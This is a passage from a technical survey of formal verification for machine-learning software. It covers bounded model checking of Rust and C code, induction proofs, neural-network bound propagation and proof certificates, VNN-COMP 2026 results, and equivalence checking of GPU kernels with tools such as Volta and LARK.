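Delmas and colleagues report eleven bugs that Kani found in four Rust projects: two in a network protocol library, two in Amazon's virtual-machine software Firecracker, one in a language for access rules and six in a time library. Existing tests had missed all of them. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, independently found one but missed others. In the network library, Kani took 20 seconds to find a failing input for a function that decides how much data fits into a packet, after a fuzzer had tried more than 16 million inputs without finding one. The fault lay near the point where the length field grows from one byte to two, a tiny part of the input space.

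One bug in the time library shows why the property should not come from the code's current output. A function subtracted instead of adding for certain negative durations. An existing test used the wrong answer as its expected value, so it passed. The researchers wrote a contract based on the documented format of the data, and Kani found the error.

The largest application is the effort to verify Rust's standard library. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, but the library contains thousands of functions with "unsafe" operations that the compiler does not fully check. Cook and colleagues built a generator that writes a harness for each suitable function, and Kani runs all 16,748 harnesses on every code change. According to Delmas and colleagues, a full run takes about 69 minutes.

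Cook and colleagues report that 11,970 of these harnesses passed and 4,778 failed, although Delmas and colleagues describe the harnesses as "verified". The failures came from missing models, timeouts and unsupported features. The generator skipped another 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they work with types that the caller chooses. So about 35% of the library's 33,955 functions have an automatically generated harness that passes.

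Most of these passes came from checks for general errors, such as reading outside an array, which a function that always returned the wrong number could pass. Only 295 came from checking a function against a written contract. Volunteers and researchers wrote a further 694 harnesses with contracts by hand.

The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find smaller problems, including wrong results from vector shift operations and incorrect safety comments. Cook and colleagues take the lack of vulnerabilities as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. That is plausible, but serious bugs could remain in the code for text strings, iterators and operations shared between threads, which the verification has covered only partly or not at all.

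For numerical kernels, Kani's most important gap is its lack of models for many vector instructions. Cook and colleagues traced many of the failed harnesses to 813 library functions that Kani does not model, 721 of them vector operations. A bounded check of the fast dot product needs an exact model of the instruction that adds neighbouring products. If the model left out that instruction's saturation, the check would pass despite the bug. Contributors to the campaign tested models of 565 vector operations on random inputs and found two bugs, but they did not prove the models correct.

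### Checking the code of neural networks

A trained network can also be written as a C program, with its weights as constants. A software verifier can then check the rounded arithmetic that the program performs, whereas most specialised network verifiers assume exact real numbers. Rounding can change whether a property holds. For example, some networks apply the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), to each neuron's output. In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit floating point, its value falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

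In earlier attempts to verify network code, engineers often went back to exact arithmetic or relied on testing. To measure the tools' progress, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which they describe in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and the researchers established beforehand whether it holds. They gave eight verifiers, including CBMC and ESBMC, up to 15 minutes of processor time per program.

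On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. They reached no verdict on the rest. The averages hide large differences between the tools:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
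| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

All of CBMC's wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't hide faults. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts were worse, because they labelled faulty programs safe. Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that a tool analysed the program properly, since about half the programs are safe and guessing would often give the right answer. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, although they ran its competition version unchanged.

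Many of the false alarms involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code is not part of the program. When the researchers supplied an implementation of these functions, nearly all of CBMC's wrong verdicts on the affected programs disappeared. But the extra code also made the formulas harder to solve, and CBMC reached a verdict on far fewer of those programs.

Size was the other obstacle. The average tool correctly solved 42% of the programs containing a single network layer with two to ten values, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. It solved 3% for small control networks, which handle tasks such as docking a spacecraft, and none for networks that estimate probability densities. In one group of artificial networks with two hidden layers, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, ten of them on the narrowest networks, which had four neurons per layer. By contrast,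 specialised verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

Progress since then has been uneven. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC gave hundreds of wrong verdicts because of a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for extending bounded results to runs of any length. The error became known only when Manino and colleagues released the first version of their benchmark. The 2024 version, the one in the table, gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong verdicts.

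## Proof over all program states and all network inputs

Bounded model checking covers the dot product up to 64 terms. A real network may need 14,336, and unrolling the loop that far would probably take too much computation. An unbounded proof removes this limit. For machine learning systems, "unbounded" can mean that the proof covers all program states or that it covers all network inputs, and the two call for different methods.

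An unbounded proof about code covers every state the program can reach, however long it runs. For a trained network, it covers every input in a stated region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. This is difficult because the region contains far too many inputs to try. The length of the run usually isn't a problem, since most of these networks perform a fixed number of operations.

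### Invariants and induction

An invariant is a statement that holds when a program starts and that every step preserves. By induction, it then holds in every state the program can reach.

In the reference version of the dot product, let sₖ be the value in the accumulator after k terms. The invariant is:

−32,640k ≤ sₖ ≤ 32,385k

Suppose the number of terms n is at most 65,793. The proof has three steps.

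1. Before the loop starts, k = 0 and s₀ = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds after k terms and at least one term remains. The next product lies between 255 × −128 = −32,640 and 255 × 127 = 32,385, so the new sum lies between −32,640(k + 1) and 32,385(k + 1).
3. Since k + 1 is at most 65,793, the new sum is at least −2,147,483,520 and at most 2,130,706,305. The accumulator can hold every number in that range, so the addition doesn't wrap around, and the invariant holds after k + 1 terms.

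The accumulator therefore never overflows for any n up to 65,793, and the proof is no longer for 65,793 terms than for two. At 65,793 terms, the lowest possible sum is only 128 above the accumulator's lower limit, so one more term can cause an overflow. If all the sums were positive, 66,311 terms would be safe.

The invariant is stronger than the property it proves, which is only that the accumulator stays within its 32-bit range. A direct proof of that property by induction fails. For example, the property holds in a state where the loop has added three terms and the accumulator holds 2,147,483,647, but adding the next product can break it. The program can never reach this state, because three terms add up to at most 97,155, but the property alone doesn't rule it out. Finding an invariant that rules out such states is usually the hardest part of such a proof. The proof of the language-model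 server Vosti, examined in a later section, also depends on an invariant.

A method called k-induction can sometimes prove a property without a stronger statement. It first uses a bounded check to show that the property holds in the first k states of every run. It then proves that whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

Suppose a program swaps two buffers at every step, and the one in front must never hold more than 4,096 numbers. Ordinary induction fails because the front buffer could be within the limit while the back one, which moves to the front next, exceeds it. k-induction with k = 2 succeeds because if the front buffer was within the limit in two consecutive states, each buffer has been in front once, so both are within the limit.

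For the dot product, k-induction doesn't help. Starting from the unreachable state above, the loop could add any number of zero products before a positive one causes the overflow. Excluding this would require a k as large as the number of loop iterations, which amounts to unrolling the whole loop. Earlier versions of ESBMC also implemented k-induction incorrectly.

### How tools check a loop

An engineer can write an invariant into the code as part of a loop contract. The contract may also list the variables that the loop can change and give a measure that shows the loop ends. For the dot product the measure is n − k, which falls by one at each step and can't go below zero. A tool then checks that:

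- the invariant holds when the program reaches the loop
- one pass through the loop, starting from any state that satisfies the invariant, preserves it and lowers the measure
- the invariant, together with the fact that the loop has ended, implies whatever the rest of the program needs.

Checking a loop with an invariant takes one copy of the loop's body instead of 14,336. CBMC and Kani accept loop contracts. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, rely on invariants throughout. Both translate the code and its annotations into formulas for an SMT solver, usually Z3. The invariant is the tool's only information about earlier passes through the loop, so the tool may reject a correct program whose invariant is too weak.

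In Lean and Rocq, the engineer writes the induction as a mathematical proof, with automation for routine steps. This takes more work than SMT-based verification, but the trusted base contains the proof assistant's kernel instead of an SMT solver and the translation into the solver's formulas.

SMT-based proofs can be fragile. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a Dafny proof about VeRAPAk, a neural network verifier. The solver timed out when it had to handle the invariants of three nested loops together, so the researchers moved the innermost loop into a separate method with its own contract. Proofs that involved multiplying or dividing one variable by another could also break after changes to unrelated code, so they put this arithmetic into separate lemmas and hid it from the rest of the proof.

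The same approach works for the dot product. Each term xᵢwᵢ multiplies two variables, but an engineer can prove its range once in a lemma. The loop proof then involves only addition and multiplication by constants, which solvers handle well.

### Bounding the output of a network

A trained network has no loop invariant to find. A verifier instead computes bounds on the values that each layer can produce. A small network with one input and two neurons shows how this works:

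z₁ = x + 1

z₂ = x − 1

y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The ReLU function, common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The input x ranges from −2 to 2. The output y is 0 until x reaches −1, rises to 2 at x = 1 and then stays at 2. The property to prove is that y is always less than 2.1.

**Interval bound propagation** computes lower and upper limits for each value in turn. Here z₁ lies in [−1, 3] and z₂ in [−3, 1]. After the ReLU, the intervals are [0, 3] and [0, 1]. The largest possible difference is 3 − 0 and the smallest is 0 − 1, so y lies in [−1, 3].

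This result is correct but too loose to prove the property, since the true maximum is 2. An output of 3 would need both x = 2, to make the first neuron as large as possible, and x ≤ 1, to make the second neuron zero. The method does not detect this conflict because it keeps only the two intervals and does not record that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

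**Linear relaxation**, the basis of the CROWN family of methods, tracks the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. *Verification*, a chapter of the manual for the Lean framework TorchLean (discussed below), gives the usual choices for these lines. For a neuron whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

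An upper bound on y needs the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

ReLU(z₁) ≤ ¾(z₁ + 1) = ¾x + 1.5

ReLU(z₂) ≥ αz₂ = α(x − 1)

y ≤ (¾ − α)x + 1.5 + α

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of the last line is still 3. With α = ¾, x cancels out and the bound falls to 2.25. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so tools search for good values of α. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a poor search can only loosen it.

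**Branch-and-bound** closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, one split at x = 1 is enough:

- For x from −2 to 1, z₂ is never positive, so the second neuron outputs 0. The first neuron's input now ranges only from −1 to 2, and its upper line gives y ≤ ⅔(x + 2), which is at most 2.
- For x from 1 to 2, neither neuron's input is negative, so y = (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2.

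Both results are below 2.1, and the two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds. In general, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes, the verifier repeatedly picks unresolved cases, splits them, computes new bounds and discards the cases it has proved safe. It stops when no unresolved cases remain, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out.

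An image gives a network thousands of inputs, so verifiers often split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative instead of splitting the range of a pixel. If the signs of m neurons' inputs are uncertain, this can produce up to 2ᵐ cases. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

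### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP measures how far these methods scale. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely across the 24 problem sets, seven of which appear below.

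| Problem set | Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 parameters | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
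| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust | seven-layer convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some older problems have become easy. The aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each.

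The number of parameters doesn't predict well how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the photo classifier, although some of those problems let only a single pixel change. It left more than a third of the transformer problems open, though the transformers are over a thousand times smaller. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products poorly. The competition's transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Today's language models have billions of parameters, so these results give little reason to expect similar proofs for them soon.

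Neurons of uncertain sign also make verification harder. One problem set includes networks that a tool has rewritten to contain more such neurons while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in the set, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 94.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One such network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. Verification proved that 66.0% of the images keep their correct label when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. α,β-CROWN timed out on about 5% of 60,000 problems from six networks of this kind, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The 60 competition problems deliberately over-represent hard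 cases, so the 22 unsolved ones understate how well the method usually performs.

The competition also shows why a verifier's answer needs evidence. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a problem set built to contain hard-to-find counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A wrong "safe" verdict can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

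The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer problems were safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method, but a program that always answered "safe" would also have scored 200, because the set's designers had removed most problems with easily found counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, got full marks on two problem sets even though it relies on sampling and optimisation and its developer describes its "safe" answers as unsound.

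The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. As verifiers become this quick to write, inspecting their code becomes a less practical way to establish trust in them.

### Proof certificates

When a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the counterexample through the network. A "safe" verdict has no such quick test, but the verifier can produce a proof certificate, which records the steps of its proof so that a separate program, the checker, can accept or reject it. If the checker is correct, a fault in the verifier can lead to a rejected certificate but not to a false theorem.

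*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) gives two conditions for making it worthwhile to check a neural network verifier's results with a separate checker. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and its acceptance must provide a strong guarantee. Verifying a mature neural network verifier directly would be close to infeasible.

The example network shows what a certificate contains. On the branch where x is at most 1, a violation of the property would have to satisfy three inequalities:

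y − ⅔x ≤ 4/3

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −2.1

The first inequality comes from the upper line for the ReLU, and the last states that y is at least 2.1. The certificate for this branch is the list of multipliers 1, ⅔ and 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. Both variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so no violation can exist on this branch.

In general, the inequalities have the form Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states what the checker has to confirm about the list of multipliers λ:

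λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. Finding them may take a large optimisation program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the numbers as exact fractions, so that rounding can't affect the check.

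A full certificate is a tree with one list of multipliers for each final case. The checker must also confirm that each line bounds its ReLU and that the cases cover the whole region. If the verifier reached a "safe" verdict through a rounding error, that case fails the check and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains.

Certificates can be very large. If every safe network had a short certificate, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. On average, the best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces certificate size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%.

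The checker itself may also be unreliable. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the verifier Marabou includes a checker written in C++ that uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces this checker with one written in Imandra, a programming language and prover, and proves the new checker correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

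The same approach works for hardware. In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026), outside tools produce certificates that a multiplier circuit is correct, and Lean checks them. If any part of a certificate is wrong, the check returns false and Lean proves no theorem. The check runs as compiled code for speed, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler being correct.

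### What TorchLean checks

A certificate applies to the network that the verifier analysed, which may differ from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a framework for writing, running and verifying networks in Lean. It represents a supported network as a computation graph with an exact mathematical meaning, and both execution and verification refer to this graph.

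The main soundness argument is by induction over the operations in the graph, just as the dot-product proof was by induction over the terms. For each supported operation, a theorem states that if the inputs lie within their bounds, the output lies within the bounds the tool computes for it.

Outside solvers can suggest better bounds by sending Lean their slopes α and the assumed signs of particular neurons, which Lean uses to recompute the bounds. In the example, Lean would accept a claim that the second neuron is active on the branch where x is at least 1, because z₂ lies between 0 and 1 there, but it would reject the claim over the whole region, where z₂ can be as low as −3.

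George and colleagues tried the system on 30 problems in the VNN-COMP format, using networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Method | Properties shown safe | Checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 of 30 | yes |
| CROWN | 6 of 30 | yes |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | 6 of 30 | yes |
| Outside solver with optimised slopes | 13 of 30 | no |

The outside solver's 13 results become TorchLean guarantees only if Lean can replay them. Some of the 30 properties may also be false, so the highest possible score could be below 30. Even so, these counts are low, probably in part because none of the four methods includes the branch-and-bound search that the strongest competition tools use. According to TorchLean's manual, this search remains outside the formal boundary.

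The "yes" in the table is also qualified because these runs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed. The Lean kernel can't be used to reason about those numbers, so the results depend on trusting more than the kernel. The proof also doesn't cover GPU kernels, so engineers must test or assume that they agree with the graph.

TorchLean did better on a simpler task. A classifier for tiny images of digits, with no ReLU neurons, correctly classified 349 of 360 test images, and Lean certified 318 of them as robust to small changes. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. At present, TorchLean's contribution is a precise account of what Lean has checked, and it doesn't match α,β-CROWN in the number of problems solved.

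### The proof about VeRAPAk

If a search splits a region into cases, someone must prove that the cases cover the whole region. Davis and colleagues proved this in November 2026 for VeRAPAk, a verifier that divides a region of inputs into smaller boxes. It passes the boxes to other programs, which try to prove each box safe or find a counterexample in it. If the answer is "unknown", VeRAPAk divides the box again. A missing box could hide a counterexample, and VeRAPAk would never finish if it kept dividing a box forever.

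With a divisor of 4, for example, VeRAPAk cuts a 10-by-8 rectangle into four strips and each strip into four pieces. The Dafny proof shows that the 16 pieces lie inside the rectangle, don't overlap except at their edges, and have the same total area as the rectangle. The proof holds for any number of dimensions and any positive divisor.

To prove that the process ends, Davis and colleagues limited how many more times each box could be split. They derived the limit from the smallest gap between 32-bit floating-point numbers, since a computer can't divide a box more finely than that. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, with each pixel ranging over an interval of width 1 and a divisor of 2, the limit is 784 × 149 = 116,816 splits in succession. The proof doesn't guarantee that the process will end within a useful time.

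About 100 lines of the Dafny model describe the algorithm, and another 300 support the proof. Dafny checks everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. Three assumptions remain:

- Numbers are exact, whereas the real program uses rounded ones.
- A sorting function from the Python library NumPy works as documented.
- The programs that judge each box are sound.

The proof also applies to the Dafny model, not to VeRAPAk itself, which is written in Python. Davis and colleagues tested each Python function on 100,000 generated inputs and found no violations of the proved properties. The tests tolerated small rounding differences, so they might miss a very thin gap between neighbouring boxes.

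### What lies outside the region

Most of the image problems in VNN-COMP concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x₀, for a distance ε, if it gives the same label to every image whose colour values all lie within ε of those in x₀. A proof of this does not cover a different photograph, or the same scene in the rain, where many pixels change by more than ε. A verified share of 66% means that the verifier proved the property for 66% of the test images. A new image from a camera needs its own proof, which the verifier may fail to find.

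Proofs over a network's whole operating range are more realistic when the network has few inputs. The aircraft networks take five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft. Another VNN-COMP problem set covers controllers with two to six state variables, and its properties apply to every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of those problems. A bound on a controller's output may not prove that the whole system is safe, for instance that a car stays in its lane in a crosswind.

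Perception tasks are again hard to verify because they lack a specification. No agreed formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and a reliable one would make the network largely unnecessary.

Researchers sometimes use a second network to describe the region of inputs to be checked. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the property is that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools solved all 72 problems. These proofs cover every image that the generative network can produce from the stated range of settings, but they don't show that real slanted handwriting looks like those images.

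The sentence classifiers in the earlier table raise a similar difficulty. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers took a sentence, generated paraphrases of it and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof for one of the other 418 boxes covers a new paraphrase only if its point falls inside the box.

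## Equivalence checking between versions of a computation

A proof about a trained network applies only to the version that the verifier analysed, and most networks exist in several versions. Researchers write and train a network in a framework such as PyTorch. An export tool turns the code into a computation graph, and a compiler turns the graph into machine instructions. Engineers replace slow operations with hand-tuned kernels and often convert the weights to 8-bit integers. If the network is too large for one processor, the framework splits it across many. Each of these changes can introduce a fault.

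Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions of a computation produce the same results, or to find an input on which they differ. One version serves as the specification for the other, so nobody has to write a formula for, say, what a pedestrian looks like. According to *RESOLVE* (2026), engineers mostly validate GPU kernels by running the new kernel and a trusted one on representative inputs and comparing the outputs. An equivalence proof covers every permitted input, including those that such tests leave out.

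### Four senses of "same"

Two versions can agree in several ways:

- Bitwise equality requires the two results to match in every bit.
- Equality over the real numbers requires the two formulas to match when every operation is exact.
- Agreement within a tolerance allows the results to differ by at most a small number ε.
- Agreement on the predicted class requires only that both versions give their highest score to the same label.

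The first two differ because computers round. Take three 32-bit floating-point numbers, a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1, and add them in two orders:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so b + c rounds back to −100,000,000. Over the real numbers, both sums are 1.

GPU kernels divide long sums among many threads, which changes the order of the additions. Optimised kernels therefore almost never match their reference bit for bit, as Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) observe in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*. Integer sums don't depend on the order unless the code saturates, so a check of the two versions of the 8-bit dot product can require bitwise equality.

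A tolerance allows for rounding, but it can also hide faults. Driscoll and colleagues describe an optimisation that leaves out a clipping step. On some test inputs the resulting error looks like ordinary rounding, although it lowers the model's accuracy. Tolerances also add up. If each of five conversions changes a result by at most 0.01, the last version may differ from the first by as much as 0.05.

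Two versions of a network can choose different classes even when their scores agree within a small tolerance. If one version scores two labels at 0.501 and 0.499, changing each score by 0.002 can reverse their order. In a language model, one reversal can change the rest of the answer, because each chosen word becomes part of the next input.

The two computations can come from the same program. Vosti, the language-model server, compares two invocations of the same kernel. A later section examines this comparison.

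### Searching for an input that separates two programs

The basic method has three steps:

1. Give both programs the same symbolic inputs, such as x₁ and w₁, in place of numbers.
2. Execute each program on these symbols to get a formula for every output.
3. Ask a solver for values that make the two formulas differ.

For a dot product of two terms on an older Intel processor, the formulas are:

reference: x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

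fast version: min(32,767, max(−32,768, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂))

The solver can refute equivalence with the two-element counterexample from the first section, in which both activations are 255 and both weights are 127. The reference gives 64,770 and the fast version gives 32,767. If the activations are limited to at most 127, nothing saturates and the solver finds no difference.

For longer inputs, the checker can align the steps of the two programs. The fast version handles two terms at a time, so its total after j steps should equal the reference's total after 2j terms. Both totals start at zero. If they agree before a step and no activation exceeds 127, both versions add the same amount, so the totals still agree afterwards. By induction, they agree for every even number of terms. If the number is odd, the last term needs a separate step.

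Alignment is much harder on a GPU. Driscoll and colleagues point out that the threads of an optimised kernel may not correspond one-to-one to those of the reference. In that case, a checker can fix the input size, execute both kernels completely and compare only the final formulas.

### One compiled program or the whole compiler

A compiler produces many versions of a computation, and there are two ways to establish that its output matches its input. The first is to prove the compiler correct once, as the developers of CompCert did for C. The second is translation validation, which *SentryWard* (2026) defines as checking individual compilations instead of the compiler itself. For example, Alive2 validates single transformations made by the LLVM compiler, though *Racer* (2026) notes that Alive2's checks are bounded.

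Translation validation does not depend on how the compiler works, so it suits compilers that change often or whose code is secret. However, it has to run again for every compiled program. The compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 appeared only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so validating the program compiled for one batch size could have missed it.

Neither approach fits a kernel written by a language model, because the model doesn't derive the kernel from a source program by a series of transformations. As *LARK* points out, the only specification is a high-level module in another language. The check must compare two programs that may have little structure in common.

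### Volta

Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, compares two kernels written in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs. Compilers produce PTX from several higher-level languages, so Volta works regardless of who or what wrote a kernel.

GPU threads run at the same time, which can cause data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. Programmers prevent races with barriers, points at which threads wait for one another. The number of possible orderings is enormous, but Volta executes each kernel in only one of them and checks for races and deadlocks. Driscoll and colleagues proved that, for the kernels Volta accepts, if one ordering finishes without an error, every other ordering gives the same formulas, so one run is enough. They checked the central lemma in the proof assistant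 Agda.

This works because Volta accepts only kernels whose thread count, array sizes, memory addresses and branch outcomes do not depend on the data. Many machine learning kernels meet these conditions, but kernels that pick the k largest values do not. Some language models use such kernels to select which parts of the network to run.

Volta must then decide whether two formulas are equal. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities inside a language model's attention layers, shows why this can be difficult. For two scores, the plain version computes:

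y₁ = exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂))

FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for attention, first subtracts the larger score, M = max(x₁, x₂):

y₁ = exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(M) turns the second formula into the first. To find such identities automatically, Volta reduces the difference between two outputs to a sum of the form:

p₁exp(h₁) + p₂exp(h₂) + … + pₘexp(hₘ)

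Each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs, and the exponents are all different and have no constant term. Driscoll and colleagues proved that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so Volta can collect terms and check the coefficients. The general-purpose solver Z3 returned no answer for any of the three FlashAttention kernels in the evaluation, even when given the rule exp(x)exp(y) = exp(x + y).

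The evaluation covered kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. The times below include both the symbolic execution and the comparison.

| Kernels | Versions compared with a reference | Result | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, from an NVIDIA tutorial | 6 | 3 equivalent, 3 with data races | under 0.01 s |
| Matrix multiplication, from a tutorial | 6 | all equivalent | 129 s |
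| FlashAttention | 3 | all equivalent | 163 s |
| Attention that ignores later words | 4 | all equivalent | 12 s |
| Image convolution by a language model | 1 | equivalent | 46 s |
| Matrix multiplication by Claude Code | 3 | all equivalent | 53 s |
| Matrix multiplication by the TileLang compiler | 3 | all equivalent | 79 s |

The three rejected summation kernels assumed that groups of threads stay in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Volta also detected five known races in two open-source projects and reported none in the versions where developers had fixed them.

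While checking the convolution, the researchers found code in which 64 threads read an array of 48 elements. The extra reads returned zeros that the kernel never used, and the code ran without errors on three generations of GPU. NVIDIA's own checking tool can miss such reads. Volta rejects them, which is sensible because they may cause errors on later hardware.

Each "equivalent" result in the table applies to one set of array sizes and rests on a check of only part of the kernel's output. A GPU kernel divides its output into tiles and assigns each tile to a block of threads. Volta's evaluation compared only the first block of each kernel and assumed that the others behave the same way. The convolution's output has 302,500 columns, which blocks of 128 don't divide evenly, so the last block handles only 36 columns, a case the evaluation didn't check. Volta also doesn't support square roots,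 which rules out common normalisation layers.

### LARK

Volta's specification is another low-level kernel, which may itself be wrong. *LARK* instead compares a kernel with its PyTorch module and produces a proof that Lean checks. In advance, people define the GPU's behaviour and the meaning of each instruction in Lean, once for each kernel language. *LARK* supports PTX and CUDA for NVIDIA GPUs and HIP for AMD GPUs.

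The developers compared each instruction's definition with real hardware on random inputs and found that one instruction, which computes 2ˣ, had been modeled as eˣ.

For each kernel, *LARK* establishes three facts:

1. No two threads conflict between barriers. The model can then run the threads one after another, although the hardware runs them together.
2. A restructured model of the kernel, written by an AI agent, behaves exactly like the original instruction sequence. The restructured model has proper loops, so later proofs can use induction.
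3. The restructured model computes the same result as the PyTorch module.

AI agents write most of the proofs, and Lean checks them like the certificates in the previous section. *LARK* generates the theorem from a fixed description of the task's inputs and outputs, so the agents don't choose it.

On 12 single-operation tasks, results depended strongly on the model writing the proofs. GLM 5.3 verified 10 kernels in PTX, 9 in CUDA and 10 in HIP. Two smaller models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, verified only the three simplest kernels in each language. On a harder set of five kernels that combines several operations, including attention, Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five and GLM 5.3 verified one. The failures came from agents running out of attempts or budget, so they are not evidence that the kernels are wrong.

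*LARK* tested whether it would accept faulty kernels by making single changes to verified ones, such as removing a barrier or altering a loop limit. It rejected all 42 altered kernels, but because it rejects anything it can't prove, the reasons matter more than the count. Static checks before the proof stage caught 11, and 10 failed because two specific threads collided. For 18, an AI analyst showed that the altered kernel computed a different function. Lean rejected the theorem statement for the other three, which needed an assumption outside the task's description.

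The researchers also tried ten kernels from open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang. Nine passed. In the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, one thread reads a cell that another may be writing. The kernel discards the value, so the race never changes the output and ordinary tests can't reveal it.

These theorems are about adapted kernels, and nine of the ten had at least one change to their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs also rely on a Lean definition of each PyTorch module, which an AI agent wrote and which was checked against PyTorch only by testing.

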